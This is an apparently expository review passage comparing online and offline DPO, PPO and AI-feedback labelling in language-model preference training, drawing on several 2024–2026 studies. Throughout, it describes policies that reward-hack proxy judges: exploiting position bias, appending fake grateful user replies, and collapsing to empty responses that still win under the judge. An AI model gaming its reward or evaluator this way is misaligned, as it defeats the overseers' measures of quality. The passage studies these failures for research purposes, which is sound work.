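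In the converse case, the policy is fully flexible and the reward model is restricted. There are again two equally good responses and a bad one, but the reward model must give the bad response the average of the two good responses' scores. When fitted to comparisons, it gives all three the same score, so a policy trained on it stays at the reference policy. DPO trained directly on the true preferences finds the optimum.

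In one case, online DPO also beats both reward-based training and offline DPO. Shi and colleagues restrict the reward model and the policy in the same way and set the true rewards to 24, 12 and 0. Reward-based training and offline DPO both fit comparisons between reference samples and settle at about $x=1.5$, with a value near 15.6. Online DPO concentrates on the comparisons that its current policy produces, moves to $x=4$ and reaches a value of about 20.3.

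Shi and colleagues argue that, in language models, a restricted policy is a more common problem than a restricted reward model. A reward model only has to score finished text, while the optimal policy has to encode, at every token, how that choice affects the reward of everything that could follow. They tested both restrictions on GPT-2 Large by freezing parts of the network, treating an existing harmlessness reward model as the truth. With half of the policy's layers frozen and a perfect reward model, reward-based training did better than DPO. DPO did better when the full policy was trainable and the reward model could train only its last block and output layer. Both differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but the tests used small models and a single dataset.

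The cases that favour DPO in Shi and colleagues' analysis assume that its labels come from the true preferences, including the labels on fresh online samples. The frozen-reward-model loop violates this assumption. When a learned reward model labels the pairs, DPO inherits the same errors as PPO and loses its advantage over a badly fitted reward model. The unfavourable case still holds, because it needs only a restricted policy and labels that agree with the reward PPO is maximising. Online DPO then fails to maximise the proxy reward, but if the proxy's top-scoring responses are exploits like C, this failure can leave the policy with more gold reward than PPO would get.

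## Who labels the fresh pairs: the online AI feedback experiment of 2024

Guo and colleagues' method, online AI feedback, uses a large language model instead of a reward model to label the fresh pairs. Human raters strongly preferred the resulting policies to those from offline DPO and from reinforcement learning. In one control, a reward model labeled the pairs instead, and the policy got much worse. That control is more informative than the main result for anyone planning to run DPO online with a frozen reward model.

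### The design

The policy in most runs was PaLM 2-XS, the extra-small version of a Google language model, after supervised fine-tuning, and the annotator was PaLM 2-L, the large version. The prompts came from three preference datasets: TL;DR, for summarising Reddit posts, and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. Offline runs used the human comparisons in those datasets. Online runs used only the prompts, and the policy sampled two responses to each.

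For every pair, the annotator received a description of a good response and was asked to choose response 1 or 2. Guo and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to the tokens "1" and "2". Because language models tend to favour one position, they repeated this with the responses swapped and averaged the results. Only the identity of the winner went into the loss. With hard labels like these, no finite reward margin between the two responses minimises the DPO loss.

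The team tried DPO, IPO and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration). The SLiC loss is $\max(0,\,1-\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the log-ratio gap between the preferred and rejected responses. With their $\beta$ of 0.002, this loss reaches zero only at a gap of 500. Summaries of a few dozen tokens are unlikely to produce a gap that large, so the gradient with respect to the gap was probably the same for every pair throughout training.

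Gemini Pro, another Google model, judged the automatic comparisons, to reduce the risk that a policy would win only because it had fit its own annotator's preferences. For the human evaluation, three raters scored responses from 1 to 5 and picked the best. Averaged over the three datasets, Gemini Pro agreed with human preferences 70.2% of the time and PaLM 2-L 70.7%.

### Fresh pairs against a fixed dataset

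Human raters compared the online and offline versions of each loss.

| Task and loss | Online wins | Tie | Offline wins | Online quality | Offline quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, DPO | 63.74% | 28.57% | 7.69% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Summarisation, IPO | 64.81% | 31.48% | 3.71% | 3.84 | 2.93 |
| Summarisation, SLiC | 71.43% | 26.98% | 1.59% | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.60% | 21.20% | 20.20% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
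| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.26% | 35.90% | 3.84% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

The percentages fit whole-number counts out of small totals, such as 58, 26 and 7 out of 91 for DPO on summarisation, and 45, 17 and 1 out of 63 for SLiC. If those were the real totals, the online lead is still far too large to be due to chance, but the differences between the three losses aren't worth interpreting.

The team compared the best checkpoint from each DPO run, so the table doesn't show how offline training ended. On summarisation, offline DPO's win rate against the supervised model dropped sharply around step 3,500, after about 450,000 training pairs. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on the fixed pairs. Online DPO kept improving over the experiment's 12,000 steps, but overtook offline DPO only after step 4,000.

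These comparisons changed two things at once. The online runs used fresh responses, and PaLM 2-L, rather than people, labeled them.

### How much came from the labeller

On summarisation, human raters also compared four policies: online DPO, offline DPO and two reinforcement learning baselines. The RLHF baseline used a reward model trained on human comparisons, and the RLAIF (AI feedback) baseline used one trained on PaLM 2-L's labels. The raters preferred online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, RLHF 6% and RLAIF 3%, and called the remaining 26% ties. Both baselines followed a recipe from earlier work by Harrison Lee and colleagues. The paper describes their training method only as policy-gradient training, without calling it PPO, so the result is weak evidence about PPO.

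Online DPO used PaLM 2-L to judge responses the policy had just written. RLAIF instead used a reward model that was trained on PaLM 2-L's labels before policy training began and then stayed frozen. The two methods therefore differed in how feedback reached the policy, although Guo and colleagues argue that only the learning procedures differ because the same model provides the feedback in both.

The control removes this difference by running online DPO with RLAIF's reward model. The resulting policy still beat RLAIF, but it won less than 30% of the time against online DPO trained on pairs labelled directly by PaLM 2-L, with Gemini Pro as judge.

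The advantage can be divided roughly between the change of labeller and the change of algorithm. Gemini Pro preferred the directly labelled policy to RLAIF 82.4% of the time on summarisation, a gap of 1.54 on the Bradley-Terry scale. Using the annotator instead of the reward model accounts for at least 0.85 of that gap, or 55%. The switch from reinforcement learning to online DPO accounts for at most 0.69, equivalent to a win rate of about 67%. This estimate assumes that win rates add up as the Bradley-Terry model implies and that the control also used the summarisation task. A finer split isn't possible because the paper gives only a bound for one control comparison and no figure for the other. The remainder also isn't purely an effect of the loss, since the two algorithms had their own hyperparameters.

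Guo and colleagues attribute the large benefit of direct labelling to the frozen reward model's unfamiliarity with the policy's later outputs. But the reward model may have been an imperfect copy of PaLM 2-L even on familiar text, and it scored each response alone, whereas the annotator read the two together. The control changed all three factors at once, so we can't tell from it which mattered most.

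### Smaller annotators

The team repeated online DPO on summarisation with smaller annotators, one of which was the same size as the policy. The table gives online DPO's win rate against each alternative, as judged by Gemini Pro.

| Annotator | vs supervised model | vs offline DPO | vs RLAIF | vs RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.31% | 35.80% | 41.30% | 50.44% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.93% | 46.71% | 52.45% | 63.89% |
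| PaLM 2-L | 95.24% | 82.12% | 82.38% | 87.46% |

With either of the smaller annotators, online DPO lost to offline DPO. Fresh responses didn't make up for labels that were worse than human ones. The result depends on the task, though. On helpfulness, with a PaLM 2-S policy, online DPO beat offline DPO 59.44% of the time even with the extra-small annotator.

Gemini Pro and PaLM 2-L may share some preferences, which would inflate the result in the bottom row, but human scores on summarisation confirm the direction of the effect. Those scores were 3.95 with the large annotator and 3.41 with the extra-small one, compared with 3.46 for offline DPO and 3.38 for RLHF.

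Annotator size has a similar effect in newer models under GRPO. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on school mathematics problems, with rewards from frozen language models that judged each solution without seeing the reference answer. At the start, Qwen2.5 judges with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters accepted 45%, 27% and 16% of the wrong answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter policy. After 100 to 150 steps, they accepted 99%, 86% and 47%. The policy's accuracy on held-out problems fell from 33% to 9% with the smallest judge and was unchanged with the largest. Size only partly predicts how many wrong answers a judge will accept, since judges of 7 and 8 billion parameters from two other model families ended up accepting 89% and 76%.

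### Language model annotator or trained reward model

A language model annotator has no obvious advantage over a learned reward model on familiar text. PaLM 2-L matched human preferences on summarisation 73.2% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's reward model matched its own labellers, although the data were different. The advantage is clearer on harder comparisons. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites results on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a labeller notices subtle changes in content and ignores style. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 78.9% right, while a leading 8-billion-parameter reward model got 46.6%, worse than guessing.

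A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set can still be a poor guide to what happens in training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge and trained smaller models to imitate it, some by reasoning before scoring and others by scoring directly. Fine-tuning greatly narrowed the gap between the two kinds in agreement with the gold judge. When they supplied rewards for GRPO, the direct scorers led to reward hacking, while the reasoning judges produced policies that the gold judge rated highly. Those high ratings were partly due to reward hacking too, because the policies had learned a style of response that the gold judge overrated.

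Reasoning judges also take a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues hosted theirs on four machines with eight GPUs each, as many as they used to train the policy. A trained reward model needs only one pass over each response.

An annotator that takes written instructions is easier to correct than a reward model. In early experiments by Guo and colleagues, the policy began writing the user's grateful reply after its own answer, presumably because the annotator chose such responses more often. The researchers stopped this by adding a sentence to the annotator's instructions. With a reward model, they would probably have needed new comparisons and another round of reward training.

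### Length

Online DPO produced longer responses than the other methods, and both people and language models tend to prefer long responses. Guo and colleagues therefore sorted the summaries into six groups by length and compared average human scores within each group. Online DPO scored higher than the other methods at similar lengths, so length alone doesn't explain its lead. The comparison doesn't show how much length added to the overall scores. It also doesn't hold the prompts fixed, and posts that call for a long summary may differ from posts that don't.

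On the helpfulness task, the team tried to shorten responses by changing the annotator's instructions. Asking it to favour helpful and short responses cut the average length from about 120 tokens to 90, and asking for very short ones cut it to 40. Human quality scores fell from 4.08 to 3.72 and then 3.26, compared with 3.19 for the supervised model. Offline DPO scored 3.44, so the 90-token policy probably kept a real advantage over it, while the 40-token policy did not. Another precaution is to choose checkpoints by a length-normalised reward, as Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta did in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025).

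### Two samples, or the best against the worst

Sampling two responses and using both takes the least computation of any way to form a pair. It requires two generations and either two reward-model scores or two annotator calls, one for each order of the responses. But many of the pairs are nearly tied. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, two random responses differ by 1.13 on average, and at that gap Bradley-Terry gives the higher-scored one a 76% chance of being better. The highest- and lowest-scored of eight responses differ by 2.85 on average, which raises the chance to 95%.

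Pairing the best response with the worst therefore gives cleaner labels for the same number of updates, as long as the reward model's scores are sound. Lanchantin and colleagues chose this method for its simplicity and stability. It suits a reward model better than an annotator that can only compare responses. For eight responses, a reward model computes eight scores, while the annotator needs at least ten comparisons to find the best and worst, or twenty calls if it judges each pair in both orders.

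Drawing more samples also finds more of the reward model's mistakes, and very bad rejected responses cause a separate problem. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 400 responses per prompt from the starting model, scored them with a reward model and ran offline DPO on the resulting pairs. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing the best and worst of 400 gave a length-controlled win rate of 42.0% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, compared with a published 48.2% for the best and worst of five. Pairing the best of 400 with the worst of five gave 49.1%.

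The problem, then, was the choice of rejected response. Xiao and colleagues compared seven positions in the score distribution and found that rejected responses worked best when taken from two standard deviations below the mean. They treat the worst of five responses as a substitute for that position, but if scores are normally distributed, the worst of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, while the worst of 400 is about 3 below. The exact position may matter less than avoiding the extreme tail. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses also gave the lowest training loss, which suggests that the policy overfitted to distinctions that were too easy.

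Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, put the emphasis on the preferred response. If preferred and rejected responses come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi(y|x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Where $\pi_w$ is close to zero, the policy's probability stays low for a wide range of $\pi_l$, so two different sets of rejected responses can lead to similar policies. In their experiments, better preferred responses reliably improved the result, and changing the rejected ones made little difference. If this is right, wide pairs help mainly because they contain better preferred responses. However, the independence assumption fails for the best and worst of one set of samples, and the choice of rejected response clearly mattered in the experiments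 of Xiao and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues drew all their pairs from the starting model, so an online loop, which samples new pairs as the policy changes, might be less affected.

### Active selection and why random pairs were hard to beat

A more elaborate option is to generate a large pool of responses and label only the pairs that seem most informative. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that extra responses are cheap and human labels are expensive. That reason mostly disappears when a reward model does the labelling, because scoring a response takes less compute than generating it.

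*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random selection in online DPO. The active method first keeps the prompts on which the policy's responses have the highest entropy, meaning the policy is least certain what to write. From those prompts, it takes the pairs with the widest gap in implicit reward. The baseline labels the same number of pairs, picked at random. The study trained four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, for 625 steps each.

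The proxy judges were a weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one (Skywork), a safety-specific one (Beaver) and three sizes of GPT-5. Each judge labelled the training pairs and also measured the final win rate against the supervised model, so a high win rate may only mean that the policy learned to produce responses that its judge rates highly. Seven standard benchmarks tested whether the policy had kept its general ability.

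Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and policy, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. With the full GPT-5 model as judge, a policy trained on general instructions had a win rate of 54.7% with random pairs and 49.0% with active selection, so active selection did not improve on the supervised model. With Skywork as judge, the two methods were often close, for example 60.9% and 61.5% for Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness. A cycle of selecting, labelling and updating took 9 seconds with random pairs and 181 seconds with active selection.

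Oh and colleagues suggest that responses from the current policy are so relevant to it that almost any pair is useful. The selection rule may also be flawed. If the judge's label matches the policy's ranking of a pair with a wide implicit gap, DPO gives that pair little weight. The entropy formula sums log-probabilities over the whole response without dividing by length, so it favours prompts with long answers. Oh and colleagues tested only this rule, and a better one might still beat random selection.

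Active selection looked most useful where training was fragile, but the evidence that it stabilises training is weak. On harmlessness with DeBERTa as judge, Gemma-2B lost an average of 12.4 points of benchmark accuracy with random pairs and only 0.4 with active selection. But on general instructions with the same judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost an average of 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random pairs. Each average covers three runs, so one collapsed run can dominate it.

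One collapse shows how misleading the proxy win rate can be. The average response from Gemma-2B, trained on Beaver's labels, fell from 206 characters at the start to 59 at step 200. From step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty. Empty responses are harmless, and the policy's win rate under Beaver was above 70%.

Uncertainty may be more useful for deciding who labels a pair than for deciding which pairs to label. In 2025, Xu and colleagues used a pairwise reward model that also estimates how far each pair lies from its training data, and sent only the uncertain pairs to a strong language model judge. For the same number of judge calls, this gave more accurate preferences and better policies than sending pairs at random. They used policy-gradient training, but the method for choosing a labeller needs only two responses to the same prompt, which online DPO already produces.

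## Does fresh sampling reduce reward hacking? Google DeepMind's controlled test

In the online AI feedback experiment, a large language model labelled the fresh pairs, so it didn't show whether fresh responses still help when the labeller is a small frozen model trained on the offline comparisons. Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in May 2024, using a simulated judge to measure true quality throughout training. Online policies were generally better than offline ones at the same distance from the starting model, and they also reached a higher peak quality. But online training didn't stop reward hacking, as both kinds of policy got worse once they had drifted far enough from the starting model.

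### A simulated human judge

To observe reward hacking, researchers need a measure of quality that the policy isn't directly trained on. Collecting human judgements at every checkpoint is too expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model labels the comparisons, a proxy reward model learns from those labels, and the policy trains against the proxy. The researchers can then check at any point whether the gold score is still rising with the proxy score.

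Tang and colleagues adapted this method to compare online with offline training. They used four datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's separate sets of helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and comparisons from Chat Arena, where users vote between two chatbots' answers. For each task, they trained an 11-billion-parameter gold preference model on the original labels and used it to relabel the training set. The policy and the proxy preference model, which takes both responses as input, each had 770 million parameters.

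The offline method trained the policy directly on the relabelled dataset. The online method first trained the proxy on that dataset, then used it to label pairs that the current policy had just generated. Both methods used the IPO loss with hard labels. The offline policy's labels were more accurate because they came from the gold model itself rather than from the proxy, which only approximated it.

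The proxy slightly favoured one of the two response positions, although Tang and colleagues had randomised the order during its training. Online training easily exploited even this small remaining bias, so the team ran the proxy on every pair in both orders and compared the results.

### Quality against drift

For each checkpoint, Tang and colleagues recorded the drift and the win rate against a fixed opponent, as judged by the gold model. The opponent had trained online on the gold model's own labels, an advantage none of the tested policies had. They compared policies at equal drift because some settings make a policy drift much faster than others.

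On all four tasks, quality rose and then fell as drift increased, for both online and offline policies. At the same drift, online policies generally won more often, and their peak was higher. The difference in peaks was larger on summarisation and helpfulness than on harmlessness and Chat Arena.

Uneven tuning probably doesn't explain this gap. Every online run used 4,000 steps, a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and $\beta=0.1$. The comparison pooled offline runs with three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1, and either 4,000 or 20,000 steps, so offline training had many more chances to produce a good policy at any given drift. This argument is weaker for summarisation, because the online setting came partly from earlier work that had tuned it extensively on that task.

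Comparing the methods at equal drift ignores the extra computation that online training needs to generate text and train a proxy. The gold model is also only a stand-in for human judgment. It belongs to the same model family as the proxy, which was trained on its labels, so the two may make the same mistakes. If a policy exploited a mistake they shared, the experiment would record it as an improvement.

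### Why online runs still hack the proxy

The proxy learned from the original dataset, but the online policy gradually stops writing responses like those in it. Tang and colleagues measured how often the proxy agreed with the gold model on response pairs from successive stages of an online run. Agreement fell as training went on, which they suggest partly explains the later decline in quality.

A wrong label can move the policy as far as a right one. If the proxy labels 80% of pairs correctly, right labels outnumber wrong ones by 60 percentage points. At 60% accuracy the margin is only 20 points, so the policy can keep drifting while each step improves it less. Quality can even start to fall while accuracy is above 50%, if the proxy's mistakes involve larger quality differences than its correct labels. The exploit in the earlier three-response example is an extreme case, because the proxy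 ranks the worst response first.

Agreement may also fall for reasons other than unfamiliar text. Training makes the responses that the proxy overrates more common, so its mistakes appear more often in fresh pairs than they would in a random sample. As the policy concentrates on fewer kinds of answer, the two responses in a pair may also become more alike, and so harder for any labeller to rank. The accuracy figures are also fairly rough, because each comes from a single run and 64 prompts and has a standard error of around 6 points.

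### The same data in a different order

Online training may have done better despite its worse labels because a changing policy generates a wider range of responses than a fixed dataset contains. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, with the proxy's labels, and trained a new policy on them offline. Using the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the same starting model is trained on the same batches. They then shuffled the pairs, which kept the coverage the same but meant that the new policy no longer trained on each pair at the stage when the online policy had generated it.

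Shuffling removed most of the benefit on three of the four tasks, where the shuffled data did little better than the ordinary offline dataset. Chat Arena was probably an exception, with results much closer to those of online training. In a shuffled run, the policy may train near the start on responses that only a much later policy would generate, and near the end it may still be training on the starting model's responses. Partial shuffling lowered performance only when the order was heavily disturbed, so a little staleness seems harmless.

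Better responses in the offline data didn't close the gap either. Tang and colleagues built offline datasets from the outputs of their online policies at different stages and had the gold model label every pair.

| Where the two responses came from | Result of offline training |
|---|---|
| Original dataset, close to the supervised model | A strong baseline |
| Supervised model and online policy at step 800 | Similar, with the better choice depending on the task |
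| Online policy at steps 800 and 4,000 | Worse, despite the contrast between responses |
| Online policy at step 4,000, for both | Only slightly better than the supervised model |

The last row is the most surprising, because the policy at step 4,000 had a very high win rate, yet a model trained offline on its outputs ended up far below it. Offline IPO theory predicts that the trained policy will improve on the policy that generated the data. Tang and colleagues suggest that this prediction fails because the theory assumes the data cover every possible response. The supervised model would seldom write responses this good, so learning which of two is better teaches it little about the ordinary responses it does write.

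The original dataset did well because its responses closely matched what the supervised model wrote at the start of training. Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned that model on both responses from every pair in all four datasets. This favoured offline training, which would probably have done worse on comparisons between responses from an unrelated model.

The effect of data order depends on the loss. Tang and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which fine-tunes the policy on the better response in each pair and ignores the worse one. Online training still beat offline training on two of three tasks, but this time training on shuffled online data did as well as online training. A plausible explanation, which the experiment doesn't establish, is that imitation raises the probability of a good response wherever it came from. IPO also lowers the probability of the worse response, which has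 little useful effect on the policy's output if the policy rarely writes either response.

Larger policies narrowed the gap between online and offline training but didn't close it. Tang and colleagues trained policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters against the same proxy. At these sizes, shuffled online data came much closer to true online training on two of three tasks, while the gap between online training and the ordinary offline dataset shrank more slowly. Peak quality rose with size but came at about the same drift. The larger policies also over-optimised, since a bigger policy doesn't make the proxy more accurate.

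### Ranking responses and writing them

DPO and IPO train a policy to rank responses, using the implicit reward as the score. Poor ranking is a plausible explanation for the offline policies' weaker results, since the proxy ranked responses more accurately. The proxy reached 70% to 90% accuracy on its training data, depending on the task, while offline policies peaked at about 70%.

But a policy's ranking accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of its writing. Among offline checkpoints, Tang and colleagues found little correlation between accuracy on the preference dataset and win rate. Online policies wrote better responses even though they ranked the dataset's pairs slightly worse than chance and their own samples no better than chance.

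This makes sense because an offline policy trains on the same kind of pairs throughout, so it can keep improving at ranking them. As soon as an online policy learns to prefer one kind of response, its next pairs come from the new distribution, so it never has to become good at ranking a fixed set. Each step still shifts probability towards better responses among those it already writes.

The offline policies improved much less directly. During training, the probability of the dataset's preferred responses fell, most sharply in offline runs. The offline policies lowered the loss by reducing the probability of the rejected responses even more. The lost probability has to go to other responses, and an offline run has no labels to show whether those are any good.

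### Over-optimisation without a reward model

A month after Tang and colleagues' paper, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied this offline decline in more detail in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven values of $\beta$, for a total of 63 combinations. For 256 held-out prompts, GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries with those in the dataset.

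All three losses showed the same rise and fall, even though there was no separate reward model to exploit. Runs with weak regularisation usually did best after a quarter of an epoch, or about 23,000 comparisons, and then got worse while they kept drifting. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and began to over-optimise almost at once. IPO limited drift better than the other losses, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no over-optimisation. The main results cover one dataset, but DPO and SLiC showed similar trends with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on Anthropic's dialogues.

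Rafailov and colleagues fitted their win rates with a formula that Gao and colleagues had developed for reward models. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, the formula is

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants estimated from the results. The gain peaks at $\log d=a/b-1$ and returns to zero at $\log d=a/b$. In terms of KL, the whole gain is therefore gone at $e^2\approx7.4$ times the drift at which it peaked, whatever the constants. The decline starts gently. At twice the best KL, a policy still has 92% of its peak gain, and at four times, 61%. A quadratic in $d$ fitted the win rates about equally well, so these proportions are only a rough guide.

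Length explains only part of the over-optimisation. DPO tends to exaggerate any preference for long responses in its data, but penalising length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. The usual training statistics were also little help in detecting it. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was strongly related to the win rate.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to offline comparisons leaving a policy free to put probability on responses outside the data. For instance, if the data contain both "A beats B" and "B beats A", a policy that always writes an unlabelled response C has the same minimal DPO loss as one that writes A half the time and B the other half. In a small simulation with a single comparison, training with each of the three losses moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data.

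Online and offline runs can therefore produce similar curves for different reasons. An offline policy drifts towards responses that nobody has labelled. Fresh sampling corrects most of that drift if the proxy is reasonably accurate, but it also keeps giving the policy new chances to find the proxy's mistakes.

### If the reward model adds no information, why does sampling help?

The proxy reward model was trained on the same preference dataset as the offline policy, so its labels on fresh responses contain no new human judgement. Under the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, processing data can lose information about its source but never add any. By this reasoning, a policy trained directly on the comparisons should do at least as well as one that learns from them through a reward model.

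Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) turned this intuition into a theorem in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They assume that the reward model can represent exactly the same functions as the log-probabilities of the available policies. Fitting the comparisons by maximum likelihood then gives the same function whether the network is a reward model or a policy. The policy that maximises this reward plus an entropy bonus must have log-probabilities that match the reward, so it is the same policy that direct training finds. A similar result holds for DPO with a reference policy if the model can represent the best solution.

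The theorem assumes perfect optimisation and says nothing about how hard each function is to learn from limited data. Swamy and colleagues argue that this is where the two methods differ. Deriving a reward from a policy is easy, because one only has to read off the log-probabilities. Going from a reward to a policy is much harder. For a text so far $s$ and a possible next token $a$, the policy's output has to reflect

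$$Q(s,a)=\log\sum_{y\,\text{ starting with }\,(s,a)}e^{r(y)}$$

where the sum covers every complete response that begins this way. A reward model doesn't have to work out these sums.

Xiong and colleagues had already suggested that recognising a good answer can be easier to learn than writing one. Swamy and colleagues add that neural networks usually learn simple functions from fewer examples. On their account, the comparisons are therefore enough to find a simple reward function, or *verifier*, and reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that does well under it. The two stages add no new information, but together they only have to consider policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas offline training has to search among all policies.

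Shi and colleagues prove that a gap of this kind can exist even when both models can represent the right answer. In their example, the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ possible features. With $n$ comparisons, a reward learner that uses this simple structure has an error of about $k\log d/n$. DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, because the structure is lost when the reward is expressed as a policy. For 1,000 features of which 10 matter, $k\log d$ is 69, so DPO would need about 14 times as many comparisons for the same error, ignoring constants. The example uses a simple linear model, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in a language model.

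### Testing the easier-verifier explanation

Swamy and colleagues used the Reddit summarisation task and trained the policy and the reward model from the same supervised checkpoint, on the same human comparisons. For the online runs, they sampled 25 responses per prompt, ranked them with the reward model and ran DPO on the best and worst. GPT-4o judged the policies' summaries against human-written ones. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports these win rates, averaged over three seeds.

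| Policy | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two epochs | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by about 6 points when both started from the supervised model and trained for the same number of steps. For the smaller model, a second stage of online training added nearly 10 points to the offline policy, while a second offline epoch added 2.5. Online training with the reward model could still improve a policy that had already trained on the same human data.

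Swamy and colleagues use "online DPO" to mean a single round in which the starting policy writes all the responses before training begins. Their experiment therefore shows the value of new responses labelled by a reward model, but not of sampling at every update. The training data differed in more than one way between the online and offline runs, although they say nothing else changed. The best and worst of 25 responses differ by 3.9 standard deviations on average if scores are normally distributed, and this wide contrast may account for some of the gain.

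The team considered several rival explanations:

- **On-policy responses are valuable in themselves.** Tang and colleagues had come close to this conclusion. Swamy and colleagues object that it gives no mechanism, since the labels come from a model trained on the old data. In principle, one could even compute the best policy for that reward model without sampling from the policy at all.
- **Offline DPO fails to stay near the reference policy.** They accept that this contributes. But earlier studies added an explicit KL penalty to DPO without completely closing the gap, and both methods used the same regulariser here.
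- **Extra samples make the optimisation easier.** Using nearly three times as much online data, by adding new prompts, raised the win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one.
- **A reward model makes better use of varied data.** The team built a narrower dataset from the supervised model's responses alone, with GPT-4o as labeller. Online DPO still raised the offline policy's win rate from 56.8% to 65.2%.
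- **Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar text.** The evidence supported this one. Reward models were better than DPO policies at picking the best of several new responses. But they also did better on held-out pairs from the original dataset, with a validation likelihood of 0.593 against 0.526 for the smaller model, so unfamiliar text can't be the whole explanation.

If the gap between online and offline DPO exists because judging summaries is easier than writing them, it should disappear when the two are equally hard. Swamy and colleagues first tested this by cutting the summaries to two words, which took almost no planning to write. Online DPO improved on the offline policy by only 1.3 points, from 21.9% to 23.2%. In a second test, they scored full summaries by word overlap with a human-written summary that the models couldn't see. A reward model would practically have to know that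 summary to judge well, and a model that knew it could simply write it out. Online DPO gave no improvement in this test, scoring 0.352 against 0.354 for offline DPO.

Both results match the prediction, but the overlap test has a simpler explanation. A reward model that isn't given the human summary may be inaccurate, and bad labels would remove the benefit of fresh responses under almost any theory. The paper's explanation also implies that the gap should close once there are enough comparisons to determine the policy directly, but in the 2025 version the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as the team varied the amount of data. The team concludes that the available dataset is much too small for the gap to close. That may be right, but it leaves this prediction untested.

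Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, challenge part of the argument more directly. They trained reward models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be very hard. A policy's implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, slightly more than a separate reward model (98.0%), even though the policy never generated a single correct route. So a policy can learn to rank routes without learning to generate them, and the difficulty of generating them doesn't by itself make its implicit reward less accurate.

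A policy can rank answers correctly and still almost never write a correct one, because the ranking depends only on how probabilities change relative to the reference. Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can rank every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin $\delta$ while its chance of writing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, that factor is about 22,000, so a starting chance of one in a trillion would rise to at most about one in 45 million.

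They attribute the weaker generalisation of implicit rewards to a dependence on exact wording. Training that raises a policy's implicit reward for one response may leave the reward for a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it, while a separate reward model relies more on its internal representation of the text. In tests with six language models, separate reward models generalised better to paraphrased and translated responses, but not when the subject changed from general instructions to mathematics or code. In online DPO, many fresh responses will be new wordings of familiar content, for which a separate reward model is more reliable.

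Razin and colleagues' result therefore changes the explanation for why a reward model is the better judge, but doesn't remove the reward model's advantage. It also fits Tang and colleagues' finding that offline policies can be good at ranking responses but poor at generating them.

A better judge still can't explain the results of the shuffling experiment, because the shuffled runs had the same responses and proxy labels as the online run but did much worse on most tasks. The data-processing inequality limits how much information the labels contain, but not how easily gradient descent can use it. The most likely explanation is that a reward model can provide useful labels for responses outside the dataset, and that a policy learns most from those labels when the responses are close to what it currently generates.

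## PPO and online DPO on the same reward model: the asynchronous training study

A policy learns most from responses close to what it currently generates, but generating new ones before every update is slow. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured how well different training methods tolerate stale responses, meaning those generated by an earlier version of the policy. The study is also a fairly well-matched comparison of PPO with online DPO, because both used the same frozen reward model and the same number of updates. PPO was slightly better when every response was fresh, but online DPO tolerated stale responses far better.

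### Why train on stale responses at all

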